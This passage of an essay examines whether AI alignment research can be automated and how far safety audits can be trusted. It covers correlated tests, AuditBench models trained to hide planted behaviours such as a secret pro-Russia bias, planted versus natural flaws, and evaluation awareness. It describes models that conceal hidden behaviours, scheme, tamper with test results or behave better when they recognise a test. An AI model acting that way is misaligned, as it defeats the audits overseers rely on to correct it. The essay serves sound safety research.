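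Research that makes AI systems more capable has fewer of these problems, because developers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute suspects that agents may not speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research, because alignment may offer few tasks where researchers can safely learn from the outcome.

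### Ten tests that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but all ten may assume the same theory of why AI models behave as they do.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any tests. A safe system passes every test, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time, provided the theory behind the test is right. If the theory is wrong, the test is useless and an unsafe system always passes. Let s be the chance that the theory is wrong. The chance that an unsafe system passes n tests that all rely on the same theory is

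s + (1 − s) × 2⁻ⁿ.

The table takes s as 10 per cent, except in the first row, and assumes that different theories fail independently.

| Tests, all passed | Chance that an unsafe system would pass them all | Chance that this system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tests, theory certainly right | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 tests, one theory | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 tests, one theory | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 tests, two theories with five tests each | 1.6% | 1.6% |
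| 10 tests, ten theories | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Someone who overlooked that the ten tests relied on the same theory would put the risk at 0.1 per cent when it was really about 9 per cent. Ninety more tests of the same kind would hardly change the true risk, while splitting the original ten between two theories would cut it to less than a fifth of that figure. A crash programme that ran many more tests without finding new kinds would mostly gain false confidence, as the German navy did from its repeated reviews of Enigma.

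In practice nobody knows s. Researchers who have not noticed an assumption will in effect set s to zero, and looking for correlations between pairs of papers may not reveal the problem. Suppose that two results each have an even chance of being wrong, and a third is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right. Any two of the three then look independent, but together they determine the third. (Tunny combined its impulses by the same rule.)

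### How much of alignment is ordinary science

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it. Some research aims simply to raise a number. Ordinary science, such as biology, requires judgement, but experiments keep correcting it. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the distant future, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual skill, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

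Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate scientific work, because they want AI systems that can do good biology and computer science. If they succeed, alignment researchers can use the same methods to automate their own experiments, and the automated researchers can then help with the conceptual part of alignment research. The reconstruction of Tunny is a good example of the kind of science he means, because the codebreakers could test it against thousands of signs of key.

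This reply is a strong answer to anyone who thinks alignment research is all guesswork. Bowkis and colleagues accept that fields correct their errors when hypotheses are easy to test. The disagreement is mostly about the last step, deciding to trust a stronger system because of good experiments on weaker ones. Carlsmith expects very capable systems to be more likely to scheme and better able to tamper with test results. He also thinks it quite possible that agents will find capabilities research easier than alignment research. This is one reason he wants developers to hold back.

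In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes verifying an output from verifying the process that produced it. Bletchley Park could verify its outputs by reading the decrypts. Carlsmith suggests that much of the alignment problem comes from having to manage as output verification becomes less reliable.

Leike is also optimistic, partly because the change is gradual. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that during 2025 Claude took over writing almost all research code, reading most transcripts, and running audits that look for misaligned behaviour in other models. He expects an automated alignment researcher to arrive through many small improvements, so developers can adapt their safeguards as they go. In a separate exchange about correlated errors, he says people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can instruct models to avoid the errors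 they find. He also thinks most of a project's small judgement calls matter little.

Human review of this kind should work for errors that people can see when they look. It helps less with errors that both agents and reviewers miss, which are the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Leike concedes that getting models to perform better on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's weakest points and that researchers have made little progress on it.

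### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that this is true of academic research, including alignment research. If so, people could supervise agents whose research they could not have done themselves. Enigma is an extreme case in favour of the claim, since a bombe might take many hours to find a key that took minutes to check.

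Leike discusses some exceptions with his audience. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption. He therefore limits his claim to research.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that checking research includes checking for what it leaves out. If someone asks an AI system whether a paper has missed an important idea and the system names one, a person can usually see whether it is right, but there is no similar way to check an answer that nothing is missing. Developers could reward the system for every real gap it finds and still not know how many it missed.

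One of Wentworth's examples is about how quickly the brain reabsorbs its chemical messengers. He found two published figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Anyone who repeated both experiments would probably get the same two numbers and might attribute the difference to the complexity of biology. Wentworth thinks one figure rests on a false assumption, because the experiment measures how fast the chemical clears from the gap between cells, which isn't the same as reabsorption. Repeating the measurements would not reveal this mistake, though it is easy to see once someone suggests it.

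Carlsmith replies that biologists could probably test this explanation once an AI system had proposed it. He also says that the problem isn't special to alignment, because companies will face it when they want AI systems to suggest better model designs. Both points seem right, but they mainly help with ideas that somebody has already proposed. Developers who miss an idea in a safety assessment may release a dangerous system, which is more serious than the wrong number a biologist may publish.

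Codebreakers had a similar problem when a bombe run produced nothing, but they could afford to try again the next day.

### Two papers that agents could not write

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some evidence on both inventing and checking. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle.

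An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model and separate funds for experiments. It could search the web and delegate work to other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

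The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' scientific judgement was much worse. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

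Checking seemed to go better. Each agent could send its finished paper to a separate AI reviewer. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. But it listed the most damaging faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

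This fits Leike's claim that checking is easier, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. Testing whether the AI reviewer could recognise good research would have required some good papers as well.

The study is small, and the human reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan further trials with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

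They also found no significant cheating. The agents gave up their initial, attractive claims when the evidence didn't support them. The papers' faults were obvious to people who had spent months on the same questions, but alignment researchers will often have to evaluate answers to questions that nobody has already worked through.

### Hiding a flaw and asking an auditor to find it

Researchers can create a test with a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone unaware of it to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a large scale, with 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

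They used two methods to plant each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described tests in which the behaviour had appeared. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, again using two methods. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods produced 56 models.

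The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
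| Conversation, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the audits worse. Changing a model's internal activity to make it honest often led it to claim faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The agent also sometimes misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

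The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, it succeeded in an average of 51.3 per cent of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Suppose a model has an even chance of a hidden flaw, and an audit would find that flaw 35.5 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only from 50 to 39 per cent. With the best tool, which has a 58 per cent detection rate, it falls to 30 per cent. Assuming no false alarms is generous. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent always made ten guesses, so the study does not show how often it would report a flaw in a sound model.

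Repeating audits would help less than the average success rate of 35.5 per cent suggests. If every audit independently had that chance of success, 16 in a row would all miss a flaw less than once in a thousand times. But ordinary conversation revealed one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 audits, and succeeded in only 1 of 16 on one of the models that opposed AI regulation. An agent that doesn't ask about regulation the first time probably won't ask the tenth time either. Changing the method helped much more than repetition would, as a tool that examined the model's internal activity raised that figure to 14 of 16.

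### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find because researchers put it there through brief training on one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, examined 33 models with planted behaviours. By comparing each model's internal activity with that of the original, the team could often tell what the extra training had been about, even when the models were processing unrelated text. The method worked less well when the team mixed unrelated material into the training. A natural flaw might also develop gradually, with no clean original for comparison.

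*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. The researchers gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that a given quirk appeared about equally often with each. Quirks were still much easier to find with the same tools in some versions than in others. They were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training, and usually far harder when a clean model had picked them up by learning from another model's answers.

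These results suggest that audits of planted flaws are too optimistic, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model, which can make these audits too pessimistic. One set of models, trained to give yes-or-no answers about whether to buy a car, had become worse at ordinary conversation, and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor would learn less from such a model than from an undamaged one with the same hidden rule.

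Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The more general ability a model regained, the more the tool could help to recover its hidden rule. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, success with the same tool also correlated with general knowledge, at 0.76. The sample is small, and the correlation does not prove that the damage hid the quirks, but it fits the results from the retrained models.

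AuditBench's 35.5 per cent could therefore be too high or too low for natural flaws. Wang and colleagues tried to make their planted flaws more realistic. They trained one model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, a bias that a medical model might pick up from its data. They also blended each trained model with its original to reduce the damage.

The Newmanry could check its scores against real messages that codebreakers later read, but alignment researchers have few known examples of hidden flaws that arose without being planted. Researchers can plant only flaws that somebody has already thought of, so an auditor that finds all 14 behaviours in AuditBench might still miss a flaw that nobody has imagined.

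### Systems that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the system recognises it as a test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A system can do this without an elaborate plan, as long as it has learned that certain situations, such as an improbable chance to steal its own files, usually mean that somebody is watching.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that signs that a system recognised it was being tested had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. This is one run from a year ago, so it does not show how often current systems recognise tests. Researchers can also count only the cases in which a system shows signs of noticing.

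A simple calculation shows when awareness becomes serious. Let a be the share of tests that an unsafe system recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. In the others it misbehaves with probability m. The chance that it passes n tests is

(1 − m(1 − a))ⁿ.

If m is 10 per cent, n is 50, and a safe system always passes, then 50 clean results provide the following evidence, in decibans, that the system is safe.

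| Share of tests recognised | Chance that an unsafe system passes all 50 | Evidence from 50 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 23 decibans |
| 20.6% | 1.6% | 18 decibans |
| 90% | 61% | 2 decibans |
| All | 100% | None |

At 20.6 per cent, the tests keep most of their value as evidence. However, the calculation assumes that the system recognises tests at random. The tests that matter most may be the easiest to recognise, because opportunities to do great harm are rare in ordinary use and researchers have to invent them. Fifty clean results could then be worth much less than 18 decibans.

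Researchers can try to make tests more realistic, but models can pick up subtle clues, including clues about who wrote a text. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because they think capable models are increasingly hard to fool. If agents also write the tests, they may leave clues that no human reviewer would think to look for.

More testing can make up for some of this loss. If a system recognises nine tests in ten, developers need about 520 clean results to get as much evidence as 50 would otherwise give. No number of clean results is enough if the system recognises every test.
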